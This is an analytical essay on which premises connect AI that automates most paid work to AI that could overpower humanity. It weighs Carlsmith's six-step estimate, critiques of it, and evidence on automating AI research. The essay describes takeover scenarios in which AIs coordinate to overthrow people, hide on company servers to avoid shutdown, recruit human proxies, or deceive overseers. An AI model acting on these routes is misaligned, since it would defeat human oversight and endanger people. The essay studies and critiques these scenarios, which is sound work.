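# The premises between economically transformative AI and strategically decisive AI

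## What separates AI that transforms the economy from AI that could overpower humanity

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a forecast that, within some number of years, AI systems will be able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. Many end with the claim that such systems could overpower humanity even if people organised to resist. That claim does not follow from the forecast without further premises about how AI systems improve, whether they can act together, what they can do in the physical world and how wealth turns into power.

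*Economically transformative AI* can do most paid work, or changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategically decisive AI* is an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that could defeat organised human opposition if it tried. A *bridging premise* is a claim that an argument needs to get from the first to the second.

### Definitions by output

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was about to make AI risk a priority. His rough definition is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version counts AI as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

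- it could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives a change of that size;
- it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's total wages;
- it is itself the main driver of such a change, as a technology of surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

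The wage condition measures output, and one could in principle check it against payrolls. But AI researchers, army officers and the engineers who run power grids together earn a small share of the world's wages, so AI could do the work behind 60% of wages while people still held all of those jobs. Karnofsky's concept is not purely economic, because an AI could meet the weapons condition by changing how wars go. Showing that AI will soon meet the wage condition therefore does not show anything about weapons. Karnofsky did think that AI with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some domains, and so meet another of his conditions too. He offers this link between the conditions as a judgement, without evidence.

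OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a similar measure in its April 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" could mean that a system finishes a job without help, or that it chooses and pursues its own goals. Only the second meaning is relevant to conflict with people, and the charter does not make clear which one OpenAI intends. The charter covers power separately, in a commitment to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

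### An advantage over opponents

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual term for what strategically decisive AI would have, a *decisive strategic advantage*. Katja Grace's summary of his chapter on the subject, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), describes this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom also considers whether the holder would use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

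A decisive strategic advantage exists only relative to someone else. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. Economic output, by contrast, can be measured without reference to rivals, as a country's steel production can be counted without knowing how much its neighbours make. If two rival countries each acquire AI that multiplies their production by ten, both economies are transformed, but neither country gains an advantage over the other.

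In a dissenting note to Grace's summary, written in 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, while a team with $100 billion would need a hundredfold increase. With a thousandfold increase, he thought, the $1 billion team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs. He allowed that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could change these conclusions.

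"World domination" is vague. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more precise standard, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, alone, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while continuing its own development, and would plausibly be willing to do so. The definition of strategically decisive AI above leaves out willingness because whether an AI *would* try is a separate dispute. Sotala's (2018) *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* sets a lower bar, defining a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe might mean ten million deaths or more. An AI could use such an advantage and still lose, so evidence that AI could do terrible damage is not enough to show that it could win.

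### A workforce that could not take over

In a hypothetical large economy, AI does every civilian job, including bookkeeping, programming, lorry driving and surgery. Each copy works for whichever firm pays for it, follows that firm's instructions and stops when the task is done. The copy that runs one bakery's payroll shares no aim with the copy that drafts contracts for another. People command the army and the police and can switch off the data centres.

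This economy has plenty of transformative AI by Karnofsky's wage condition. Yet none of that AI could defeat organised human opposition, because none of it is acting as a side in a conflict. Grace makes the same point more generally. The copies of an AI might together outdo the joint efforts of the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, since different people control different copies and the copies may therefore not be "a strategic unit". She adds that control of new technologies is usually divided in this way.

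Some experts forecast roughly this world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents disagree about how much human labour AI will replace, and some expect it to replace nearly all of it. None expects AI to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others, or to cause human extinction. They may be wrong, but a better forecast of automation would not be enough to show that.

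The bakery economy does have a weak spot. Soldiering, policing and guarding data centres are paid jobs too, and a society that has automated everything else will feel pressure to automate those. Human command of force may not last. That is a reasonable worry, and it is also a new claim, about competition and politics, which needs support of its own. Other changes to the case that would make it dangerous need support as well. In order, the bridging premises are:

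1. AI that can do most paid work can also do AI research, the work of designing, testing and training new AI systems.
2. Automated AI research speeds itself up, and no shortage of chips, data or time for experiments halts the acceleration early.
3. Firms and states build agents that pursue long projects with little supervision, because such agents pay better than tools that wait for instructions.
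4. Many copies of an AI can act as one, even against the wishes of the people who run them.
5. AI can act on the world through existing networks and through *human proxies*, people who carry out physical or legal acts for it, knowingly or not.
6. AI could keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without people, so that winning would not cut off its own supplies.
7. Control of wealth becomes political and military power.
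8. A technical or economic lead of the size in question is enough to beat opponents who fight back.

Few arguments need all eight premises. An argument that AI could win by force in a week would depend little on the premise about wealth, and an argument that AI could wait for people to hand over control might not need a rapid acceleration in research.

### Three outcomes under one name

Writers who warn that AI could "take over" can mean different things. An AI system, or a coalition of AI systems, might overpower humanity. A group of people might use AI to overpower everyone else. Or humans might lose control gradually, without a battle, as they hand over more and more decisions. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes these scenarios and considers only active seizures of power by AI.

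The first two outcomes can begin from the same lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might replace international anarchy with a hierarchy under its own rule. If the AI escaped control, it "might itself become the hierarch". Amadori and colleagues find that experts who expect one state to dominate and those who expect extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), warns of the version in which humans hold the power, with a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence.

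Which bridging premises an argument needs depends on the outcome it predicts. A government that uses AI to seize power needs a decisive lead, but it does not need copies of an AI to conspire, because it already has soldiers, courts and a treasury. A gradual loss of control does not require a lead. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related slow route, in which smaller harms compound until a modest shock sets off cascading failures. An argument is incomplete if its evidence supports one of these outcomes but its conclusion is about another.

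Bales finds a similar slip in the use of the word "power", which can mean *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, or *power-over*, roughly the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, and so do the patients, without anyone having to lose. Illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls *domination*, always has a loser. A simple argument holds that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. The first premise concerns power-to, because the standard reason to expect AI to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. The second premise is true only of power-over, so the argument is invalid. Forecasts of what AI will produce also concern power-to, so they are open to the same objection.

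Bales offers two ways to repair the argument. The first is that AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or prevent interference. This works only if an AI is strong enough to control people but weak enough to profit from their work or fear their resistance, a range of ability he calls the Goldilocks zone. It works most simply if force serves the AI better than trade, which is far from obvious, because people would retaliate and would have AI of their own to help them. The second is that AI systems might gather resources until too little remains for humans. This requires them to have vast goals for which more resources are always better, since a modest goal would take only modest resources.

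Bales also distinguishes domination from two other ways humans could lose: *incapacitation*, the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement*, humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Disenfranchisement could happen without incapacitation if, for example, humans kept most of the Earth and lived well on it while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy. He ends with ten claims that bear on radical disempowerment: four about the goals of AI systems, three about their ability to gain power, and three about the circumstances. Disempowerment doesn't require all ten to be true, and would not be guaranteed even if they were. He judges the existing arguments for them speculative. His paper mostly assumes that AI will acquire great power and studies what would follow, so it defends the bridging premises only lightly.

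### When a text argues for a premise and when it assumes it

A text *argues* for a premise if it gives reasons or evidence for it. It *assumes* a premise if its conclusion needs the premise and it gives none. The test for whether the conclusion needs the premise is whether it still follows without it. If it does, the text doesn't have to defend the premise. If it doesn't, the premise needs a reason, either in the text or in a work it cites on that point. Repeating the premise more confidently doesn't count as a reason, and neither does a definition. For example, someone who writes that AGI is near, and defines AGI as a system that pursues its own ends, has included the premise about agents in the definition without defending it.

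Bostrom argues for one of the premises, according to Grace's summary of his chapter. He holds that a project will gain a decisive advantage if its lead over rivals is large enough, and he gives reasons why the lead might be large, including a fast rise in ability and slow diffusion of ideas. Christiano disputes his conclusion. Pimpale finds that much other writing on AI policy assumes, often without naming the idea, that a big enough lead in AI would bring world domination.

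*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI onto separate claims about capability, goal-directedness, situational awareness and power-seeking. Separating these claims helps because strong evidence that AI is capable can otherwise be mistaken for evidence that it pursues long-term goals. Whether a premise is argued for or only assumed does not settle whether it is true.

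### Multiplying premises and adding routes

A route to strategically decisive AI can be unlikely even if each of its premises is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a route needs five premises, and each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With eight such premises, it falls to about 17%.

The condition "if the ones before it hold" matters because premises about AI may well stand or fall together. For example, a world in which AI does excellent research is probably also one in which it can run long projects. If five premises each have an 80% chance when considered alone, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if they always hold or fail together. Multiplying the stand-alone figures gives the right answer only when the premises are independent.

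The chance of an AI takeover is higher if it could happen by several routes. Sotala concedes to critics that any single takeover story depends on many details being right, but replies that many different stories end badly. An AI might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might stay confined while everyone follows its advice. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage, none of which excludes the others. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%.

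But routes are seldom independent. Suppose all three routes need many copies of an AI to act as one, that there is a 50% chance of this, and that each route then has an independent 40% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 39%. Adding more routes that depend on the same premise could not raise it above 50%. A premise that many routes share therefore deserves more scrutiny than one that only a single route needs.

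The routes counted in an estimate must also lead to the outcome being estimated. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Humanity has to prevent all five to survive, so an estimate of total extinction risk should include them all. But a state could use AI-designed weapons in a war that kills nearly everyone, even if no AI existed that could defeat organised human opposition. The possibility of such a war adds to the probability of catastrophe but not to the probability of strategically decisive AI.

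## How the main takeover arguments fill the gap

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks its argument that AI could take over into six steps and gives each a probability, which makes it the easiest of the well-known takeover arguments to analyze. Other writers mostly don't give probabilities for the bridging premises, and some assume those premises in their initial description of the AI.

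### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to roughly predict what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. A program that only writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective.

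He estimated the chance that, by 2070:

1. people will be able to build such systems at an affordable price: 65%;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them: 80%;
3. it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%;
4. some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%;
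5. this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic cut in the value of the futures open to civilisation: 95%.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have come true, so multiplying them gives the overall probability: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall probability to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual steps.

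He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Thorstad (2026) restates the six steps unchanged in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He disputes that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale, not that it could get it.

### What the disempowerment step has to carry

Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for the AI systems in his argument. He admits that some systems that meet it might pose little threat, even together. The low bar makes the first step of the argument easier to satisfy, but a later step must then establish that the systems could defeat people.

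In his step on incentives, he argues for one of the eight bridging premises, the one about agents. He reasons that planning helps with many tasks people want done, that training a planner may be the cheapest way to get a useful system, and that planning may appear in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it. He leaves 20% for doubt, mostly because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead.

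Carlsmith's argument doesn't need the premises about automated research and self-acceleration. Writers on AI "take-off" often conflate five things: rapid progress, progress faster than past trends, one actor far ahead of the rest, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and a single system that rewrites itself. Carlsmith separates them and assumes none of them. He does think rapid progress would make matters worse, because people would have less time to learn from failures and a lead of a few months could become a large lead in ability.

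The other five bridging premises belong to the disempowerment step: that AIs can act together, that they can act on the world through networks and people, that they can keep the physical economy running, that wealth becomes power, and that the resulting lead is enough to defeat opponents who fight back. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that bear on this step, including hacking, money, human labour, automated infrastructure, coordination and destructive capacity. He notes limits on many of them. A skilled hacking system still has to beat the defences of its own time. More computing power lets an AI run more copies of itself, but a chip factory costs billions of dollars. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have AI that does what they ask.

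He offers the list as illustration and does not derive the 40% from it. He explains the number briefly. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from humanity losing all its power. But he argues that a world that has let power-seeking AI do that much damage is already in trouble and might not recover.

So the 40% depends on both whether AI could win and whether people would correct the problem before it did. Someone who thinks AI could never defeat an army should lower the figure, and so should someone who thinks it could, but that governments would shut it down after the first disaster. These two people might give the same number even though they disagree about almost everything relevant to policy.

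A single figure can also hide how many conditions must hold for the AI to succeed. If the step required all five of those bridging premises, and they were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 83% to produce 40%. At 70% each, the step would fall to 17% and Carlsmith's total to about 2%. His argument doesn't need all five, though, because an AI that can pay or threaten workers has less need of an economy that runs without them. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into few premises can conceal the conditions inside them, and says that expanding his own would be worthwhile, though he doesn't attempt it.

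Eli Lifland makes the opposite complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that the whole breakdown may push risk estimates down because it asks what must happen for catastrophe to occur, rather than what must happen for humanity to reach a safe state. If safety also has many requirements, listing those instead would make survival look unlikely.

### Changing the 40%

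With Carlsmith's other five numbers fixed, the total is 12.8% multiplied by the figure for disempowerment. Estimates of that figure vary widely. Among the report's reviewers, Thorstad gave 0.5%, Lifland 80%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, 95%. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave a combined figure of 5% to the forecasting company Good Judgment in May 2023, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

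| Source of the disempowerment figure | Figure | Total, with Carlsmith's other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters | 5% | 0.6% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5.1% |
| Lifland | 80% | 10.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 12.2% |

The reviewers' own totals were different. Kokotajlo's was 65%, because he was more pessimistic than Carlsmith at every step. Raising Carlsmith's disempowerment figure to 100% would bring his total only to 12.8%, so anyone who puts the risk well above that must also disagree with him about an earlier step. Carlsmith later revised his total to more than 10%, which would require a disempowerment figure of about 78% if his other figures had stayed the same.

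The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They gave 80% to the possibility of such systems, 90% to the incentives and 58% to the difficulty of alignment, which here means getting a system not to seek power in unintended ways. But they gave only 25% to trillion-dollar damage, 5% to disempowerment and 40% to the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%. Multiplying the figures up to and including disempowerment gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and about 0.5% for the superforecasters. The disempowerment step alone accounts for an eightfold difference, more than any other step.

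Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about events decades away. Their forecasts are also now more than three years old. But the progress since then bears most directly on whether people can and will build capable planning systems, which the superforecasters already thought likely, and less on the step where they and Carlsmith disagreed most.

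### Arguments that begin with a united AI or a stronger one

Karnofsky addresses that step directly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems would attack and considers who would win. He asks readers to accept, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He therefore openly assumes both that the systems are agents and that they coordinate.

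Karnofsky does argue that the AIs would not have to be smarter than people. If each could do what a skilled person does from a computer, the number of copies would be enough to make them a rival to civilisation. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that the AIs would look for a base safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent property and machines for them, or the AIs might pretend to be working normally on a company's own servers. From there they could earn money, build factories, develop weapons and wait. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids local revolts that would fail until it has a real chance of success.

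He also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so each can check the others. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs on every side join forces against people. His reply works, but only because readers have already granted that the AIs would join forces. Without that concession, one firm's AI may well help to catch another's, which would restore the balance of power.

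Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not rely on coordination between AIs because it starts from a single, extremely capable system. As Karnofsky summarises him, Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers": it can improve AI, hack software across the world, manipulate people, generate vast wealth, out-plan its opponents and design cheap weapons that overpower armies. Such a system would not need to persuade other AIs to conspire with it, or spend decades turning money into influence. Bostrom's case therefore rests heavily on the premises about research and acceleration, which have to explain how such a system arises, and he gives reasons for them.

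Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also start from superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people would lose to it even though nobody can predict how, much as the Aztecs could not have foreseen guns. They also tell a story about an AI called Sable to illustrate one way this might happen. So they argue for the premise about winning. But the title is a conditional, and a reader could accept it while doubting that AI able to do most jobs would soon lead to superintelligence.

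The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) rely even more on their starting point in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. They find it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity, citing Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and then write: "Let us assume this AGI has the capacity to dominate humanity." They can fairly assume this because their subject is the trade-off between AI that escapes control and AI that obeys dangerous people. But both sides of the trade-off depend on the assumption, since this capacity is what allows either misaligned AGI or whoever controls aligned AGI to take over.

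Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's account of motive also relies on this assumption. One critic they discuss objects that seizing power has drawbacks, which might outweigh the benefits to the AI. They reply that seizing power should be easy for a sufficiently superior AGI, so the drawbacks should be small. Someone who doubts that an AGI would have this capacity has no reason to accept that reply.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) assumes that AI will become able to defeat humanity. One of its starting assumptions is that companies will keep going at least until their models could do so if they were so inclined. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task, until it can do scientific research. She then argues in detail that this training would reward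 Alex for deceiving its overseers and, eventually, for taking control.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is harder to classify because it is a scenario. A fictional American company automates its own AI research and loses control of the resulting AI. In one of two endings, the AI wins the government's trust by being useful, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, gets people to build it a robot economy and then kills them. The authors argue for the premises in the early part of the story, including the speed-up in research, in separate forecasts, but the deal between AIs and the robot economy are mostly events in the plot. A detailed story can show that a premise is coherent and help readers look for weak points, but it is not in itself a reason to think the premise is true.

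Amadori and colleagues describe a parallel argument in which a state wins while keeping control of its AI. In this argument, automated research turns a small lead into an insurmountable one, the lead yields new weapons, and the weapons easily disable every rival's defences. Its proponents expect that AI could get round shortages of chips and energy, "perhaps" by speeding up the design and production of better chips, and a good deal of the argument depends on that uncertain step. They also hold that any gap between the leader and the rest could only widen. This needs more than rapid growth, because if two rivals both double their abilities every month, the absolute gap between them grows but their ratio stays the same.

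The table below applies the test from the previous section to the three texts whose starting points differ most clearly.

| Bridging premise | Carlsmith | Cold Takes | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Not needed: he assumes no feedback loop | Not needed: the first copies run on the chips that trained them | Not needed: they start with AI superior to people |
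| Research speeds itself up | Not needed: he assumes no form of take-off | Not needed: a feedback loop would only add more copies | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Firms and states build agents | Argued: planning is useful and may emerge unasked | Assumed: the AIs "try and overthrow humanity" | Argued briefly: they cite incentives, or else stipulate it |
| Copies can act as one | Not needed: competing AIs could still leave humans powerless | Assumed: the AIs "coordinate with each other" | Not needed: one AGI is enough |
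| AI can act through networks and people | Argued: hacking, pay, persuasion and threats, with limits | Argued: allies rent servers, or AIs hide on company machines | Assumed: AGI can affect the physical world at least indirectly |
| AI can run the physical economy | Not needed for disempowerment: AI could pay or coerce workers | Assumed: AI bases build factories and robots | Assumed, as part of the capacity to dominate |
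| Wealth becomes power | Assumed: money is "obviously" helpful | Argued in part: money buys property, servers and factories | Not needed: the AGI can already dominate |
| The lead is enough to win | Argued in both directions, and put at 40% | Argued: AIs would rival humanity in numbers and resources | Assumed: "Let us assume" |

### The objection that capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an objection that applies to all these arguments in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do when someone gives it a task, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They think that people who fear a takeover move too quickly from capability to power. In their view, humans came to dominate the planet through tools and institutions rather than through continued improvements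 in their brains, and they will have AI among their tools in future.

On this view, organisations have much control over how much power an AI gets. They decide which accounts it can use, which machines it can operate and who checks its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-consequence tasks, because mistakes can do serious harm, regulators intervene and institutions take years to reorganise around a new technology. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. The result would resemble the economy in the previous section's example, with automation nearly everywhere and no AI acting as a side in a conflict.

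Carlsmith had already conceded part of this. He calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and he says success depends on the opposition as well as on the system's ability. He differs on how long people would keep up that opposition. A cautious firm that restricts its AI may lose business to a reckless one, which pressures everyone to be reckless. Warnings might not be enough either. Scientists agreed about climate change decades ago, and emissions continued.

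The AI 2027 team disputes the claim that adoption will be slow, saying that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative actors. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 and produced hours of abuse after an untested update. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and people went on asking it factual questions.

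This is good evidence that some companies and many members of the public will adopt AI carelessly, but weaker evidence about the uses that matter most for a takeover. A person who asks a chatbot to settle an argument loses little if it is wrong, whereas an army that lets one aim missiles could lose a war. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about high-stakes uses like the army's. Still, a takeover might not have to begin with those uses. If AI could recruit people and hide on ordinary company servers, as Karnofsky suggests, carelessness in everyday business would be enough for a takeover to begin.

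Karnofsky also expects people to deliberately give AI a good deal of power. It would be profitable to have AI make decisions in companies and run robots, and over time it might operate military drones and aircraft. If so, AI's capability becomes power because people keep choosing to put it in control. This seems to me the reply that Narayanan and Kapoor most need to answer, and it depends more on competition between firms and states than on any claim about intelligence.

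Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom can instead answer that a superintelligent system would not wait for people to give it power, but would find openings that nobody had thought to guard. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra intelligence would help that much. They think trained humans with good tools are already near the limit of what anyone could do in forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. That is plausible for elections and wars, where chance plays a large part, but much less plausible for finding flaws in software or designing a pathogen. In those areas, they have to rely on defenders also using AI.

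Their objection therefore most weakens arguments that start from AI able to do people's jobs and little more. Arguments that start from superintelligence avoid much of it, but they need to show that job-automating AI would lead to superintelligence. The usual claim is that this would happen through AI research.

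## Whether automating most paid work includes automating AI research

Very few people build the most advanced AI systems. Suppose, generously, that 20,000 of them work in the United States and earn $1 million a year each. Their combined pay would be $20 billion, less than 0.2% of a national wage bill of roughly $12 trillion. AI could therefore do 90% or even 99% of paid work by value without doing any of theirs.

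An argument can avoid this problem through its definition of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, for example, define AGI as AI that outdoes people at all intellectual work, which includes AI research. But anyone who starts from Karnofsky's wage condition has to give a reason to think that AI research is part of the work AI will do.

The reverse could also happen, with a few companies automating their own research while most offices, shops and hospitals carry on much as before. The US economy in late 2026 looks a little like this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from investment and share prices. Gains from work done by AI would show up in productivity, where Furman called the signs "debatable and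 not large". Meanwhile Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude came to lead about a quarter of its AI research and development between early 2026 and August.

GDP is a poor guide to what AI can do, because it reflects only the work that firms have handed over. But slow adoption is probably not the whole explanation. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. None met the group's standard for an employee, according to a result published in November 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

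### The case that broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research and development (R&D).

Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting, which divides past economic growth among its causes. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more and better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity, the part that extra labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of this to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points,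 or about 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private R&D, and about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI that could replace workers of every kind would therefore add far more to output than the same AI confined to research. These figures may understate research's contribution to output. But even if R&D drove all growth in total factor productivity, as some economists assume, Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% rise in research spending would increase output only about half as much as a 1% rise in labour.

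The argument about money explains why companies would sell AI for ordinary work, but it does not establish which jobs AI will learn first. For that, Erdil and Barnett look at the tasks researchers do. O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that an AI could do six of these by abstract reasoning alone, such as writing, coding or mathematics. The six include writing grant applications and journal articles. Only one of the five most important tasks is among them, setting standards for drug dosages and manufacturing. The other four involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett reason that an AI that could do the whole job would already be able to do many jobs that are more routine.

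The labels are their own guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they put planning and directing studies of disease beyond abstract reasoning, but not teaching laboratory procedures to students. The larger problem is that medical science is a poor model for AI research, where experiments run on computers rather than in a laboratory. Without the laboratory work, their argument rests on the claim that research requires long projects, coordination with colleagues and skilled use of software. They expected AI to acquire these abilities late, but many other office jobs need them too, so it isn't obvious that AI research would be automated after those jobs.

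Erdil and Barnett discuss one way AI research might be special, which is that better AI could do better research on AI. They think a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop this feedback loop early, though they call the evidence weak.

### Replies to the case

Critics have answered that AI research may be among the *first* remote jobs to be automated. If the earliest AI able to do a whole job is expensive to run, companies will use it to replace the most expensive workers, and AI researchers are extremely well paid. Mistakes also matter less in research, because a laboratory can discard a hundred bad ideas if the next one works. An AI that is usually wrong but occasionally brilliant could therefore be useful there long before a hospital would let it operate on patients. AI research is also lightly regulated, and AI companies understand it better than other kinds of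 work and own detailed records of it that they can use for training.

These are decent reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own work first, and they fit what has happened since. But they don't show that the companies can automate all of it, because if an AI's ideas are usually wrong, someone still has to pick out the one that works.

Critics also object to using GDP as the measure. Even if Erdil and Barnett are completely right that broad automation adds more to GDP, a country that automated research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons might gain more national power than one that automated its shops and offices. This objection matters most for the route from economically transformative AI to strategically decisive AI, because the small fraction of work that goes into research could decide who wins a conflict. It also weakens some risk arguments. If power comes from research,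 it depends on how well AI does research, and a forecast that AI will do most paid work is weak evidence about that.

### Writing code and running experiments

Research is a bundle of tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others. Epoch AI published a taxonomy of the work in 2026, modelled on O*NET. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) uses it to classify what the company's agents do. It has six phases:

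- deciding what to work on and where to put resources;
- designing research ideas and engineering plans;
- building code and datasets;
- running training, tests and hardware;
- analysing experiments and models;
- communicating findings and decisions.

AI has advanced furthest in building and running. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends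 on how inefficient the original program is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training.

At OpenAI, agents now carry out some larger jobs from start to finish. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled another model's post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, from a fairly vague prompt.

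Performance is uneven even within engineering. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users (reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

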